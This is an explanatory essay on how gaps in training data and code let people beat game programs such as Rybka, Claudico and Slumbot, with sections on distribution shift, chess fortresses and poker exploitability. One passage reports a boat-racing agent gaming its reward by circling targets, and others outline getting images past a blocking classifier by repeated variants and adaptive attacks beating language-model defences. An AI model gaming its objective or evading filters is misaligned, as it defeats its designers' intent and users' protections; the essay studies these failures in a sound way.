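# How people beat and exploit trained AI systems through gaps in their data and code

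## How gaps get into a trained system

A trained AI system is a computer program whose behaviour comes mostly from examples and only partly from code written by a programmer. Such systems play chess and Go far better than any person, and they also filter email, recognise faces and answer questions in ordinary language. They can still fail badly in situations that their examples did not cover or their programmers did not think of. A gap, or loophole, is a class of situations in which a system behaves badly for either reason. An exploit is a repeatable way of using a gap to one's own advantage. People have used exploits to beat game programs that otherwise outplay everyone, to slip malicious files past detectors and to talk AI shopkeepers into bad deals.

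### Learning from examples

To build a spam filter, its makers collect many thousands of emails, and people mark each one as spam or not spam. These marked emails are the training data. The filter is a neural network, made of layers of simple arithmetic units joined by connections. Each connection has an adjustable strength, called its weight. The weights start out random, so the first verdicts are random too. A training program then repeatedly feeds in an email, compares the verdict with the mark, and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. Nobody tells the network which words or patterns to look for. In image models, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the first layers may come to detect edges and basic shapes, and deeper layers combine these into faces or objects.

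The quantity that training pushes up or down is the objective. For the spam filter it is the average error over the n training emails:

(1/n) × [error on email 1 + error on email 2 + … + error on email n]

A kind of email that is absent from the training data adds nothing to the sum in this formula, so training doesn't push the filter to classify it correctly. A kind that appears once in ten thousand emails adds so little that the filter can get it wrong every time and still have an excellent score. The filter will still return a verdict on either kind, and that verdict may look as confident as any other.

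Language models learn in the same way on a much larger scale. Developers first train them on billions or trillions of pieces of content, then refine them, partly by reinforcement learning, in which a training program rewards outputs the developers want and penalises those they do not.

### The parts of a game program

A chess or Go program uses an evaluation function to score a position without playing it out. Before choosing a move, the program uses look-ahead search to examine possible continuations, and applies the evaluation function to the position at the end of each one.

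For decades programmers wrote chess evaluation functions by hand. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes the one in Stockfish, the program that won the 2016 computer championship. Human experts chose features such as piece values, pawn structure and king safety, and the program scored each position by a weighted sum of them. The sum was reliable only in quiet positions, so a special search first played out any pending captures and checks. The main search examined about 70 million positions a second and used rules of thumb to skip lines that looked pointless. Programs of this type contain many assumptions that have exceptions. One of Stockfish's rules assumes that passing would always be worse than making a good move. That is nearly always true in chess, but it fails in zugzwang, a position where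 every available move does damage, so the programmers added a rough test for when zugzwang is likely.

AlphaZero, which Silver and his colleagues built at the AI company DeepMind, dropped the hand-written chess knowledge except for the rules of the game. Its neural network takes in a position and returns a probability for each move and an estimate of the final result, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. That estimate is a learned evaluation function. The search then simulates continuations, favouring moves that the network rates highly and that earlier simulations have rarely tried. In training, it ran 800 simulations for each move. Go programmers measure search in visits, one for each simulation that passes through a position.

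AlphaZero's training data came from self-play, in which a system learns by playing against copies of itself. Both sides choose their moves by search. When the game ends, the training program adjusts the weights so that the network's estimate in each position moves closer to the actual result, and its move probabilities move closer to the search's choices. The penalty for a bad estimate is (z − v)², where z is the result and v is the estimate. A better network produces better games, which make better training data. According to *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021), the games are stored in a queue, and new games replace the oldest. AlphaZero started from random play and played 44 million games of chess in nine hours. In a 100-game match against Stockfish, it won 28, drew 72 and lost none.

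In self-play, however, the program's own moves determine which examples it learns from. If both copies avoid some type of position, it rarely appears in the training data, and the network's judgement of it gets little correction. Search partly makes up for this. Silver and colleagues accept that a neural network may introduce spurious errors, but argue that their search averages over many positions, so the errors tend to cancel. That argument is convincing when the errors point in different directions, but if the network misjudges a whole family of related positions in the same direction, the average will be wrong too.

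### Data, objectives and code

Many gaps come from data that omit a situation or misrepresent it. For example, a spam filter that learned only from English email may let German spam through. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) collects ten datasets that show this problem in real applications. One tests a tumour detector on tissue slides from a hospital that was not in the training data, and another tests an animal recogniser on images from new wildlife cameras. In a third, a model that identifies land use from satellite photographs was right 55.3% of the time for the Americas but 32.8% of the time for Africa, even though the training data had images from both. A situation therefore has to appear in the data often enough, and in enough variety, that the model does not rely on a shortcut, which is a cue that happens to go with the right answer in training and nowhere else.

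Distribution shift is the general term for a difference between the situations a system is trained on and those it meets in use. Koh and colleagues treat the data as a mixture of domains, such as hospitals or regions, and a shift as a change in each domain's share of the mixture. A new hospital had a share of zero in training, while an under-represented region had a share that was too small. Not every shift does harm. Koh and colleagues chose the ten datasets in their collection because performance dropped under the shift, and they list others where it did not drop appreciably, including one on recognising objects for self-driving cars in different places. Gaps in the training data are therefore good places to look for failures, but each gap has to be tested.

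Other gaps come from an objective that only approximates what the makers wanted. For example, a news app that trains its recommender to maximise clicks may end up promoting misleading headlines. The specification is the full statement of what the makers wanted, but hardly anyone writes it all down, and the code and the objective capture only part of it. Designers can bring the objective closer to the specification by giving more weight to worse errors. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) point out in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* that designers of spam filters already do this, because losing an important email is worse than seeing an advertisement. But designers can only account for harms they have thought of.

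The oldest source of gaps is hand-written code whose programmer did not foresee a case. A booking form, for example, may reject a passenger born on 29 February because its programmer forgot about leap years. Trained systems have plenty of hand-written code around the network, such as input and output filters and the software that lets a language model use tools. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a guide from the US standards agency NIST, covers attacks that exploit the statistical nature of learned systems, but leaves out design and implementation flaws that cause failures without any attacker. That limit is sensible for a catalogue of attacks, but someone who wants to win a game or get a discount will use whichever gap is easiest to reach, including those flaws.

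Gilmer and colleagues note that an attacker can also deceive a hand-written classifier or a human guard. They are especially concerned about learned systems because the failures may be counterintuitive and follow no familiar pattern of human or software error. Neural networks are also harder to correct. A programmer who forgot about leap years can find and fix the faulty line, but a neural network usually has no such line because many weights together produce its behaviour.

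### Average case and worst case

Average-case performance is how well a system does on typical inputs. Worst-case performance is how well it does on the inputs least favourable to it, which poker researchers measure for game strategies as exploitability. Training improves the average, and the usual test, on fresh examples of the same kind as the training data, also measures the average. *A Marauder's Map of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (2018) observes that nearly all learning algorithms rely on the assumption that inputs in training and in use come from the same distribution, and that this stops being true once adversaries search for inputs that make the system fail. Searching for such inputs is in effect a deliberate distribution shift.

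Suppose a website uses a classifier to block forbidden images, and the classifier is right on 99.9% of random inputs. An attacker can submit variants of a forbidden image until one gets through. If each variant has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of fooling the classifier, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − 0.999^k, which is 63% after 1,000 attempts and 95% after 3,000. Software can make the variants, so this takes little work. Once a variant gets through, the attacker sends only that one, and the classifier is wrong every time.

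The attack would barely change the site's statistics. If a million images arrive and 1,000 of them are copies of the successful variant, the classifier makes about 999 mistakes on the ordinary images and 1,000 on the attacker's, so its accuracy is still 99.8%.

The example assumes that the attacker can see the result of each attempt and try as often as needed, and that the classifier gives the same answer to the same input. A site that limits uploads, or has a person review a sample of them, makes the attack slower and more expensive. The error must also be useful, since a spam message that gets through without its advertisement is useless to the spammer. But a real attacker seldom has to rely on blind luck. Gilmer and colleagues drew random lines across the digits shown to a well-known digit classifier, whose makers had hardened it against small changes to the image. They needed a median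 of six attempts to produce an error, without knowing how the classifier worked inside.

*Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) compared random testing with a deliberate search for failures. The researchers trained a simulated humanoid to stay standing from a random starting posture. Across five trained agents, the median rate was about one fall in 110,000 attempts. Testers who tried random postures would need more than 300,000 attempts, more than training had used, to have a 95% chance of seeing a fall. The researchers then trained a second network to predict falls, using records of earlier versions of the same agent, which fell more often. For each attempt, they drew many random postures and tested only the one with the highest predicted risk. They found a fall after a median of 33 attempts.

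All of those postures came from the same distribution as the ones in training. A system can therefore have gaps even on inputs like those it trained on, if the failures are rare enough for the average to hide them. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that the method depends on the weak versions failing in ways related to the final one.

In a paper with Gilmer and colleagues, Ian Goodfellow gives his own view of how much the worst case should count. He thinks it is too optimistic in most cases to assume that no attacker will ever come, and too pessimistic to assume that one is always there. He cares about whether errors are easy to find and repeat, and whether many models share them. That seems right, and it explains why one repeatable trick can matter more than many scattered mistakes.

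### Who exploits what

An AI system can also exploit its own objective, with no outsider involved. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that the company trained to maximize its score in a boat-racing game. The agent circled in a lagoon, hitting the same three targets each time they reappeared. It scored on average 20% more than human players without finishing the race.

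When the training process itself finds a gap, the resulting system fails its designers, and a better objective might solve the problem. When people exploit a system, they usually search for the gap after training, and someone outside gains from it. A better objective may not help much then, because a program with a good objective, such as winning at Go, can still have learned from games in which some situation never came up.

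Developers can try to close these gaps with adversarial training, which adds known attacks to the training data so that the system learns to resist them. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences for language models, several of which relied on training against attacks. They acted as adaptive attackers, who know of a defence and search for new attacks against it. Most of the defences had originally been reported to stop almost all attacks, but attacks tuned to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. The researchers allowed themselves a great deal of computing power and did not try to measure how little would have been enough. Their result therefore shows that these defences can fail, but gives little indication of how much effort an ordinary attacker would need to break one.

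## Chess programs beaten through their hand-written rules

In 2008 the strongest chess program was Rybka, which had no neural network. It searched ahead quickly and scored positions using rules its programmers had written. Hardly any human could expect to beat it in an ordinary game, but the American grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura beat it that year by exploiting two gaps in its code. It could search only a limited distance ahead, and its scoring rules gave full value to pieces that could do nothing.

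### The horizon effect

Programmers measure how far a chess program looks ahead in plies. A ply is one move by one side, so a 20-ply search covers ten moves by each player. Anything even one ply past the end of the search doesn't affect the program's choice of move. Hans Berliner named this problem the horizon effect in 1973.

The program misses threats beyond its search horizon, and it may also give up material to push a loss past that horizon. Suppose it is about to lose a bishop but can delay the loss for two plies by giving up a pawn. If the delay moves the capture of the bishop past the last ply searched, the search shows a loss of only one pawn. The program gives up the pawn and then loses the bishop as well.

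University at Buffalo's *A Tricky Position For Chess Programs* describes a position from analysis of a 2006 world championship game. In one line, White ends up with a bishop and a knight against a bare king. No check or capture is pending, so a program that stops searching there scores White about 6.5 pawns ahead, which normally means a certain win. But it is Black's turn, and the king can attack both pieces at once and take one of them, after which White can no longer win. White can also insert a series of checks earlier in the line, each of which delays the king's reply, so the program must search past all of them to score the line correctly. Most programs usually handle this position properly, and the error appears only with particular memory settings.

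### Piece values in blocked positions

The oldest part of a chess evaluation function is a list of piece values. In the textbook version a pawn is worth 1, a knight or bishop 3, a rook 5 and a queen 9. Material usually dominates the total score. The values are averages over ordinary positions, in which pieces can move about. A rook is worth 5 because it can travel along open lines into the enemy position. If the pawns of both sides are locked together from one edge of the board to the other, the rook has no open line, and its owner may gain nothing from having it. Players call a position a fortress when the side with more material cannot break in.

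The chess blogger Dana Mackenzie described such a game in February 2008. Playing against Fritz 7 at reduced strength, he blundered badly and lost two rooks for two lesser pieces. Fritz then let the position close up completely. Mackenzie later gave a position from the game to a newer version, Fritz 9, at full strength. After fifteen minutes of analysis, it still scored White 2.6 pawns ahead, although Mackenzie thought any human would see within fifteen seconds that the rooks had no way in. On reflection, he found a few ways White could try to open the position, but he believed Black could answer them.

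Searching deeper does little to correct this kind of error. Moving the rooks back and forth leaves the material unchanged, so the score is as wrong at the end of a long line as at the beginning. The fifty-move rule eventually changes the score, because either player can claim a draw once each side has made fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move. That is 100 plies, far more than the programs of 2008 could search, so for most of those moves the draw was too far ahead for their search to reach.

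### Nakamura against Rybka

Nakamura had practised against programs on the Internet Chess Club. One of Mackenzie's readers had watched him give up material to block the position and then draw under the fifty-move rule. Each draw raised his rating, because the program was rated 3600 and he was rated 3300. Sam Copeland, in *Hikaru Nakamura Crushes Computer In Blitz Chess*, remembers watching him and other masters find these methods by trial and error. The program kept making the same mistakes because it could not learn from its games.

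In the 2008 game each side had three minutes for all its moves. Nakamura did not try to punish a weak opening, and let Rybka advance its pawns and gain space until the pawns were locked and neither side could make progress. He then gave up both his rooks for lesser pieces. The difference in value between a rook and a knight or bishop, called the exchange, is two pawns by the textbook count, so the two trades were nominally worth four pawns to Rybka, but in the blocked position they were worth almost nothing. *Computers in chess good or evil part two*, which also analyses the game, says the first of these sacrifices may have been a blunder but calls the position afterwards a dead draw.

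Both sides then shuffled their pieces until the fifty-move limit was close. Rybka pushed a pawn and opened the position, which was the only way to avoid a draw. Copeland calls that push a serious error. Rybka then missed a chance to set up a fortress of its own, and Nakamura broke through. He promoted mostly to bishops instead of queens and gave checkmate on move 271.

Rybka also had only 180 seconds to make 271 moves, an average of less than 0.7 seconds each, and Copeland says it was in severe time trouble when it missed the fortress. The game is therefore good evidence that a human could lead the program to open a drawn position, but weaker evidence that the program would have lost if it had had time to think.

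### The price of avoiding a draw

Rybka's pawn push follows from simple arithmetic. Suppose a program scores its blocked position at +1.5 and a draw at 0. While the draw is beyond the horizon, every quiet move seems to keep the +1.5, so the program shuffles. Once the limit comes within the search, all the quiet lines end in 0. Giving up a pawn restarts the count, and the program scores the resulting position at

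1.5 − 1.0 = +0.5

Since 0.5 is more than 0, the program gives up the pawn. If the position was really worth 0, it has given up a pawn for nothing and may have turned a draw into a loss. In general, a program that scores its position at s will give up material worth p whenever s − p is greater than its score for a draw. When the position is truly drawn and a draw counts as 0, the most it will give up equals the error in its score.

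An operator had already used this against Rybka in a serious match, played over ten games against another program, Zappa, in Mexico City in September 2007. Each side had an hour plus 20 seconds a move. The journalist Peter Doggers, who watched the fourth game from beside the board, describes it in *What a way to win*. Around move 100, Rybka's operator offered a draw. Zappa had a secure fortress and, in Doggers's view, no winning chances, but its operator declined. Zappa's operator knew that Rybka's score was above zero and that Rybka would soon have to give up a pawn to keep the game going.

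The full move record in Chess Programming Wiki's *Zappa versus Rybka 2007* supports his account. Rybka had last moved a pawn on move 60. On move 109, just before the fifty moves ran out, it pushed a pawn to a square where Zappa could take it without loss. Rybka later lost two more pawns, and Zappa gave checkmate on move 180. Zappa won the match by 5½ to 4½ and collected $10,000. If that game had been drawn and the other results had stayed the same, the match would have been tied. Zappa's programmers had not prepared any special strategy for this. The exploit happened because a human operator, Erdogan Günes, decided to play on.

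### A setting that made draws look worse

A strong program that scores a draw as 0 will sometimes accept one against a much weaker opponent. To prevent this, programmers added a setting called contempt, which lowers the score of a draw. Larry Kaufman (2008), in *The Milov vs. Rybka Handicap Match*, reports that the Rybka team set contempt to 50 in all eight games against Vadim Milov, then number 28 in the world. Programs usually express contempt in hundredths of a pawn, so a setting of 50 would score a draw as −0.5.

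Contempt makes a program avoid drawish lines, and Kaufman found that Rybka 3 handled blocked positions better with high contempt. But in the calculation above, it also increases how much material the program will give up to avoid a draw. A program that scores its position at +1.5 and a draw at −0.5 will give up as much as two pawns near the fiftieth move, instead of one and a half.

Rybka started six games of the Milov match with a handicap, playing either without a pawn or without a rook while Milov played without a knight. A program that scores a draw at −0.5 rates it as an improvement when it is 1.5 pawns behind, so its scoring favors closing the position. Kaufman often saw Rybka do this when it was behind. In one game without the pawn, the position closed early and Milov built up an attack on the king while Rybka made delaying moves until it was too late to respond. Kaufman concluded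 that he should have set contempt higher in the handicap games.

Milov won the match by 4½ to 3½, but he scored only half a point in the two games without a material handicap. Kaufman thought no human whose only advantage was playing White could score more than about 30% against Rybka, even after long preparation.

### Why the tactics faded

*Achilles heel of chess engines* (2018), from Leela Chess Zero, an open-source project that follows AlphaZero's design, describes how older programs shuffled pieces at random in closed positions and were hopeless against fortresses. Programmers addressed such weaknesses partly by adding code, and by 2018 programs had countless extra evaluation rules and searched more than 25 plies deep. Deeper search finds slow attacks and bad pawn pushes sooner, and it also partly protects Go programs from their own weaknesses.

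Nakamura tried to block the position again in 2014, this time against Stockfish and with Rybka's help. According to *Stockfish Outlasts "Rybkamura"*, he seemed to have closed every line of attack. On move 115, he pushed a pawn because Rybka's analysis indicated that White was about to break through. The push left holes around his king, and he resigned on move 147. The game was a poor test of the old trick because he opened the position before the fifty-move rule could force Stockfish to do so.

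Programmers also worked on the fifty-move problem directly. The Stockfish developer Stéphane Nicolet (2019), in *Dev Builds » 20190915-2337*, describes a change that pulls endgame scores towards a draw as the count of quiet moves rises, and names fortresses as one of its targets. Althoff and syzygy (2025), in *Why don't engines consider the 50-move rule?*, a discussion on a programmers' forum, quote a later version of the rule. If v is the score and n is the number of plies since the last capture or pawn move, the program uses

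v − v × n/212

A score of +1.5 falls to about +0.86 after 90 quiet plies. Rasmus Althoff's own program cuts the score much more sharply, to 10% of its value by the hundredth ply, so that it does not reach the fifty-move limit and then play a foolish pawn move. The reduction makes shuffling less attractive while the program can still choose a sensible pawn move. However, the program may still make a bad pawn sacrifice near the limit, because the sacrifice resets the count of quiet plies to zero, and a new position scored at +0.5 still beats a draw. To prevent this, the program has to score the blocked position correctly.

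According to Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE evaluation*, its developers added a small neural network in August 2020 that scores positions quickly enough for the program's fast search. They trained it on millions of positions scored by searches of moderate depth. In a test of 60,000 games against the hand-written evaluation, the new version won 24,193 and lost 8,543. The developers removed the hand-written evaluation in Stockfish 16.1, released in February 2024. *PAWN* (2026) puts the first Stockfish at a rating of about 2747 and Stockfish 18 at 3692, a difference so large that the old version would be expected to win none of 100 games.

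### Positions that programs still misjudge

A network that learns from a search's scores can also learn the search's mistakes, and fortresses remained difficult after the change. Monroe and Chalmers (2024), in *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*, describe a game in which Leela, using a network they had trained, built a fortress from a lost position against Stockfish. Stockfish examined 11 billion positions and scored itself seven pawns ahead. Its score stayed above +3, which corresponds to a winning chance of over 99%, for more than 100 moves, but the game ended in a draw. Without any search, their largest network put the probability of a draw at 76%. Monroe and Chalmers chose this position to show what their network could do, so it does not show how often the network recognises a fortress.

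A similar game followed in April 2025. McShane (2025), in *Man and machine*, describes how Leela gave up its queen to reach a fortress in a position that Stockfish scored as almost certainly won for itself. Stockfish later sacrificed a rook to break in, but the fortress held. The game ended in a draw after 132 moves, though Stockfish won the match.

An essay on the forum LessWrong, *Generalisation isn't actually that important*, shows a blocked position that Stockfish scored as winning until its search reached the fifty-move draw, and says that Leela did no better on such positions. This is compatible with Leela's two successes, because those fortresses arose in games between programs, while the essay's position was artificial and of a kind that self-play may seldom produce. A comment on the essay suggests why Stockfish's developers had not fixed the problem. Every change has to pass a long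 series of games between versions of the program, and fortresses are so rare that detecting them had not improved its play enough to justify the extra code.

Stockfish's developers say that Stockfish 18, released in January 2026, evaluates fortresses significantly better than earlier versions, partly because it adjusts its scores using patterns found during the search. Stockfish 19, released in September 2026, has a network that takes pairs of pawns into account, which might help in blocked positions. The announcements give figures for the gain in overall strength but no separate figure for fortresses.

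A wrong score hurts a program only if it leads to a wrong move. ChessBase's *On human and computer intelligence in chess* compares two blocked positions. In one, devised for the physicist Roger Penrose's argument about human understanding, programs scored White as losing but easily held the draw. In the other, White had to give up a bishop and then lock all the pawns to avoid losing, but programs chose a different plan and lost. *Diversifying AI* (2023), a paper on AlphaZero, includes the second position in a set of hard test problems.

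A human would have to survive long enough to reach the right kind of position before profiting from such an error, and that is now very difficult. McShane reports that in 2025 Nakamura played 16 blitz games against a version of Leela that started each game without a knight, and lost 14 to 2.

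## Poker programs and the measurement of exploitability

A chess match shows only which side won. For some forms of poker, researchers have also calculated exactly how much a perfect opponent would win against a program. They found that programs with good competition results could lose heavily to an opponent who knew their strategies.

### Best responses and Nash equilibria

In rock-paper-scissors, suppose the winner of each round gains 1 point and the loser loses 1. One player chooses rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. An opponent who always chooses paper beats rock, ties with paper and loses to scissors, so the opponent's average gain per round is

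(0.5 × 1) + (0.25 × 0) + (0.25 × −1) = 0.25

Always choosing rock would gain nothing against this player, and always choosing scissors would lose 0.25. Always choosing paper is therefore the best response, meaning the strategy that wins the most against one fixed strategy.

If the player instead chooses each option a third of the time, no opponent can gain anything on average. When both players do this, neither can do better by changing strategy alone. A pair of strategies with that property is a Nash equilibrium.

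Exploitability measures how far a strategy is from this ideal. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, give the formula for two-player zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. Let J(a, b) be the first player's average winnings when the first player uses strategy a and the second uses strategy b. A program that plays a in the first seat and b in the second has an exploitability of

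[max J(a′, b) − min J(a, b′)] / 2

The maximum is over every possible strategy a′, and the minimum is over every possible b′. The first term is what a perfect opponent wins from the first seat, and the second is what the program wins or loses when the perfect opponent takes the second seat. Averaging over the two seats cancels any advantage either seat has. For the player who favours rock, the terms are 0.25 and −0.25, so the exploitability is 0.25. It is 1 for a player who always chooses rock and 0 for one who chooses each option a third of the time.

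A strategy with zero exploitability is safe, but it may not win the most. In rock-paper-scissors, against someone who always chooses scissors, the player who favours rock gains 0.25 a round on average and the equilibrium player gains nothing. In poker, though, an equilibrium strategy can win money from opponents who fold good hands or call with bad ones. The strategy must also be unpredictable, because a player who never bluffs reveals a strong hand with every large bet, and one who always bluffs will soon get called.

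### A nearly complete solution for limit poker

In two-player Texas hold'em, each player has two private cards, and five shared cards appear over four rounds of betting. A player can fold and give up the pot, call by matching the opponent's bet, or raise. One player starts each hand with a forced bet called the big blind, and the other puts in half as much. Researchers measure results in thousandths of a big blind per hand, or mbb. A player who immediately folds every hand loses 1,000 mbb in one seat and 500 in the other, an average of 750.

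The limit version of the game fixes the size of every bet and the number of raises. *Heads-Up Limit Hold’em Poker Is Solved* (Bowling, Burch and colleagues, 2017), an extended version of a 2015 article, counts about 319 trillion decision points in it. The program Cepheus calculated a strategy for all of them by playing against itself. For each action at each decision point, it kept a running total, called regret, of how much more that action would have won than its current strategy. It chose actions in proportion to their positive regret. It reset negative totals to zero, so an action that had looked bad could return as soon as it proved useful. After 1,579 passes through the whole game, which took 68.5 days on 4,800 processor cores, the strategy's exploitability was 0.986 mbb.

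To judge whether that was small enough, Bowling and colleagues imagined a perfect opponent playing 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, for 70 years. That is about 61 million hands. The result of a single hand varies with a standard deviation of about 5 big blinds, so luck could still hide an average advantage of about

1.64 × 5 / √61,000,000 ≈ 0.001 big blinds, or 1 mbb

An opponent who played perfectly against Cepheus for a lifetime would still have a 1 in 20 chance of being behind, so for practical purposes the program has no gap left to exploit in this game.

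Bowling and colleagues also used Cepheus to test older University of Alberta programs, whose exploitability they could calculate too. The figures are in thousandths of a big blind (mbb) per hand.

| Program | Exploitability | Average loss to Cepheus |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean 2008 | 267 | 22.5 |
| Polaris 2008 | 235 | 22.2 |
| Hyperborean 2009 | 441 | 18.9 |
| Hyperborean 2010 | 135 | 10.8 |
| Hyperborean 2011 | 106 | 8.0 |
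| CFR-BR (2012) | 37 | 9.2 |

Polaris narrowly beat human professionals in 2008, although a perfect opponent could have won 235 mbb a hand from it. The 2009 version of Hyperborean lost less to Cepheus than the 2008 version did, but it was much more exploitable. Its developers had solved the game in separate fragments, which allowed more detail but gave no guarantee about the worst case. CFR-BR was about a third as exploitable as Hyperborean 2011, yet the two lost to Cepheus by amounts too close to tell apart. Cepheus plays a nearly perfect strategy but does not look for its opponent's particular weaknesses, so a program's losses to it are a poor measure of how much an opponent that did look for them could win.

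### Grouped hands and missing bets

In no-limit poker, a player can bet any amount up to all of their chips. *Superhuman AI for Heads-Up No-Limit Poker* (Brown and Sandholm, 2017) puts the number of decision points at 10^161, far too many to visit them all. Programmers therefore use abstraction, solving a smaller game that resembles the real one and then using its solution in the real game.

Card abstraction treats similar hands as identical. For the last betting round, Brown and Sandholm sorted 2.4 billion combinations of cards into 1.25 million groups. Action abstraction includes only some of the possible bet sizes. A bet of $101 requires nearly the same response as one of $100, so a program can leave it out and round it to $100. But a bet of $150 may require a different response from one of either $100 or $200. Each omitted bet size is a gap that the programmers created, and any opponent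 can reach it by betting that amount.

Claudico, a program from Carnegie Mellon University, rounded bets at random. Ganzfried (2015), in *My Reflections on the First Man vs. Machine No-Limit Texas Hold 'em*, gives the rule that he and his co-developers used. If x is the bet as a fraction of the pot, and A and B are the nearest listed sizes below and above it, the chance of rounding down to A is

(B − x)(1 + A) / [(B − A)(1 + x)]

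Suppose an opponent bets 100 into a pot of 500, and the nearest options on the list are no bet and a quarter of the pot. Then x = 0.2, A = 0 and B = 0.25, and the formula gives 1/6, so one time in six Claudico would respond as if the opponent had not bet. From then on, it would follow a strategy for a smaller pot than the actual one.

Claudico played four leading professionals in Pittsburgh in April and May 2015. Each professional played 20,000 hands, for a total of 80,000. Pairs of players received the same cards in opposite seats to reduce the effect of luck. The professionals finished 732,713 chips ahead, or about 92 mbb a hand. The university's announcement, *Pros Rake In More Chips Than Computer Program During Poker Contest* (Spice and Watts, 2015), called this a statistical tie and noted that one of the four finished behind Claudico. Ganzfried called it a fairly decisive win for the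 humans. The result was statistically significant at the 90% level but not the 95% level, which is reasonable but not conclusive evidence that the professionals were better.

Ganzfried describes two hands in which rounding led Claudico to make mistakes that lost many chips. In the first, Claudico had put nearly half of its 20,000 chips into the pot, but because it had rounded a raise down, it played as if it had put in about 7,000. It folded, although at the real pot size a call needed only about a 25% chance of winning to be profitable, and Claudico had about a 33% chance against the opponent's actual hand. In the second, an opponent raised by slightly less than the smallest size on the list. Claudico had about a 3% chance of treating that raise as a call, and it did so. It later folded a good hand after putting in about three quarters of its chips.

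Doug Polk, one of the professionals, reviewed the records of both hands with the developers. He agreed that the decisions would have been reasonable if the pots had been as small as Claudico had recorded, and he considered this problem Claudico's biggest weakness. Ganzfried does not estimate how much of the total loss came from such hands, but he argues that they could become costly against people who deliberately look for them. A longer list of bet sizes would narrow the gaps, but memory and computing time limit how many a program can include.

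Grouping cards caused a different problem. With three spades among the shared cards, a player who holds a low spade knows that the opponent is a little less likely to have a strong flush, which makes that hand better for a huge bluff. Claudico put all the weakest hands in one group, with or without a spade, so it sometimes bluffed with the wrong ones. During the match the developers stopped it from making its largest bets. Dong Kim, one of the professionals, later told Ganzfried that by the players' own analysis those bets had been making money. The players had not yet found a way to profit from the flaw.

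### Testing programs with their own strategies

In *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, Lisý and Bowling (2016) tested how much an informed opponent could win from no-limit poker programs. Calculating a full best response was impossible, so they wrote a simple player called local best response, which has access to its opponent's strategy.

At the start of a hand, this player gives equal probability to every pair of cards the program might hold. After each action, it asks how likely the program would have been to act that way with each pair, and multiplies the pair's probability by the answer. If the program would raise with a pair of aces 90% of the time and with a weak hand 10% of the time, a raise makes aces nine times as likely relative to the weak hand as before. The player then looks one action ahead. It assumes that after its own bet the program will either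 fold at once or stay in, with no more betting. When there is no earlier bet to match, the value of betting an amount a into a pot P is

f × P + (1 − f) × [w × (P + a) − (1 − w) × a]

where f is the chance that the program folds and w is the player's chance of winning if it does not. Suppose the pot is 10 big blinds and the player considers betting another 10. If the program would fold half the time, and the player would win 30% of the remaining hands, the bet is worth 5 + 0.5 × (6 − 7) = 4.5 big blinds. If checking would win the pot 40% of the time, it is worth only 4, so the player bets.

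Lisý and Bowling tested four programs, including those that had finished second and third in the 2016 computer poker competition. They concluded with 97.5% confidence that each could lose more than 3,180 milli-big-blinds (mbb) a hand, over four times the 750 that a player who always folds would lose. The competition matches between the top three programs had all ended with margins below 24 mbb. The ranking was also an unreliable guide to exploitability, since third-placed Act1 was the least exploitable program in the test even though second-placed Slumbot had beaten it.

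Lisý and Bowling attribute most of Slumbot's losses to its grouping of cards rather than to unusual bet sizes. Slumbot lost about 4,020 mbb a hand when the test opponent could only fold, call, bet the size of the pot or bet everything, options that Slumbot's own list almost certainly included. The opponent won slightly less when it could choose from 56 bet sizes. Lisý and Bowling also tested a program that kept every hand separate but had room for only a very short list of bets, which made it vulnerable to bets outside that list. The test opponent lost 536 mbb a hand to this program when restricted to bets on the list, and won 2,403 when it could use other sizes.

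That first result also shows that the test can miss weaknesses, because a full best response restricted to the same bets would have won 90 mbb. Local best response plays a legal strategy, so it cannot win more on average than a perfect opponent would. Its average winnings are therefore a lower bound on exploitability, and a high score proves that a program is exploitable. The bound depends heavily on the settings, so a low score does not prove that a program is safe. Against the 2013 version of Hyperborean, local best response won 619 mbb a hand when it could bet from the first round, but 5,062 when it had to wait until the third.

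The test also had access to the exact probability of every action with every hand, which no professional has. The professionals had to infer Claudico's strategy from the bets they saw. Lisý and Bowling did not test Claudico, but the difference between 92 mbb and several thousand suggests that human opponents may find only a small part of a program's weaknesses.

### How Libratus closed gaps during a match

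Brown and Sandholm built Libratus, Claudico's successor at Carnegie Mellon. It started with a solution to a simplified version of the game, called the blueprint, which it mainly used in the first two betting rounds. From the third round on, it solved the rest of the hand in real time, without grouping cards.

Solving part of a poker hand separately can create new gaps in a program's strategy. Ganzfried gives the example of a version of rock-paper-scissors in which the first player moves and the second then chooses without seeing that move. If a program playing second assumes that the first player uses each option a third of the time, every reply has an expected value of 0, so it may decide to always play rock. The first player can then win by switching to paper. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) classes Claudico's real-time solving as unsafe for this reason.

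Libratus avoided this by giving the opponent an imaginary choice, for each hand they might hold, between playing on against the new strategy and stopping to collect what that hand was worth under the blueprint. It looked for a strategy that made playing on no more attractive than stopping. Brown and Sandholm proved that if every estimate of those values is within Δ of the true value, the resulting strategy is at most 2Δ more exploitable than the best one available for that part of the game.

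When an opponent in the later rounds bet an amount that wasn't on Libratus's list, the program solved the rest of the hand again with that exact amount included. Brown and Sandholm could calculate exploitability in small versions of poker, where this method reduced exploitability by more than a factor of ten compared with rounding the bet to a listed amount.

In the first two rounds, Libratus still rounded most bets to the nearest size on a long list. Each day of its match against professionals, it recorded which first-round bet sizes they used most and how far these were from the nearest listed size. It chose several of them, calculated responses overnight, and added those that were ready by morning. The professionals' search for weaknesses thus determined how the program used its computing time. Libratus mostly did not try to exploit the professionals' habits, because doing so would have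 opened new gaps in its play. The added responses were approximate equilibrium strategies, so they would work against other opponents too.

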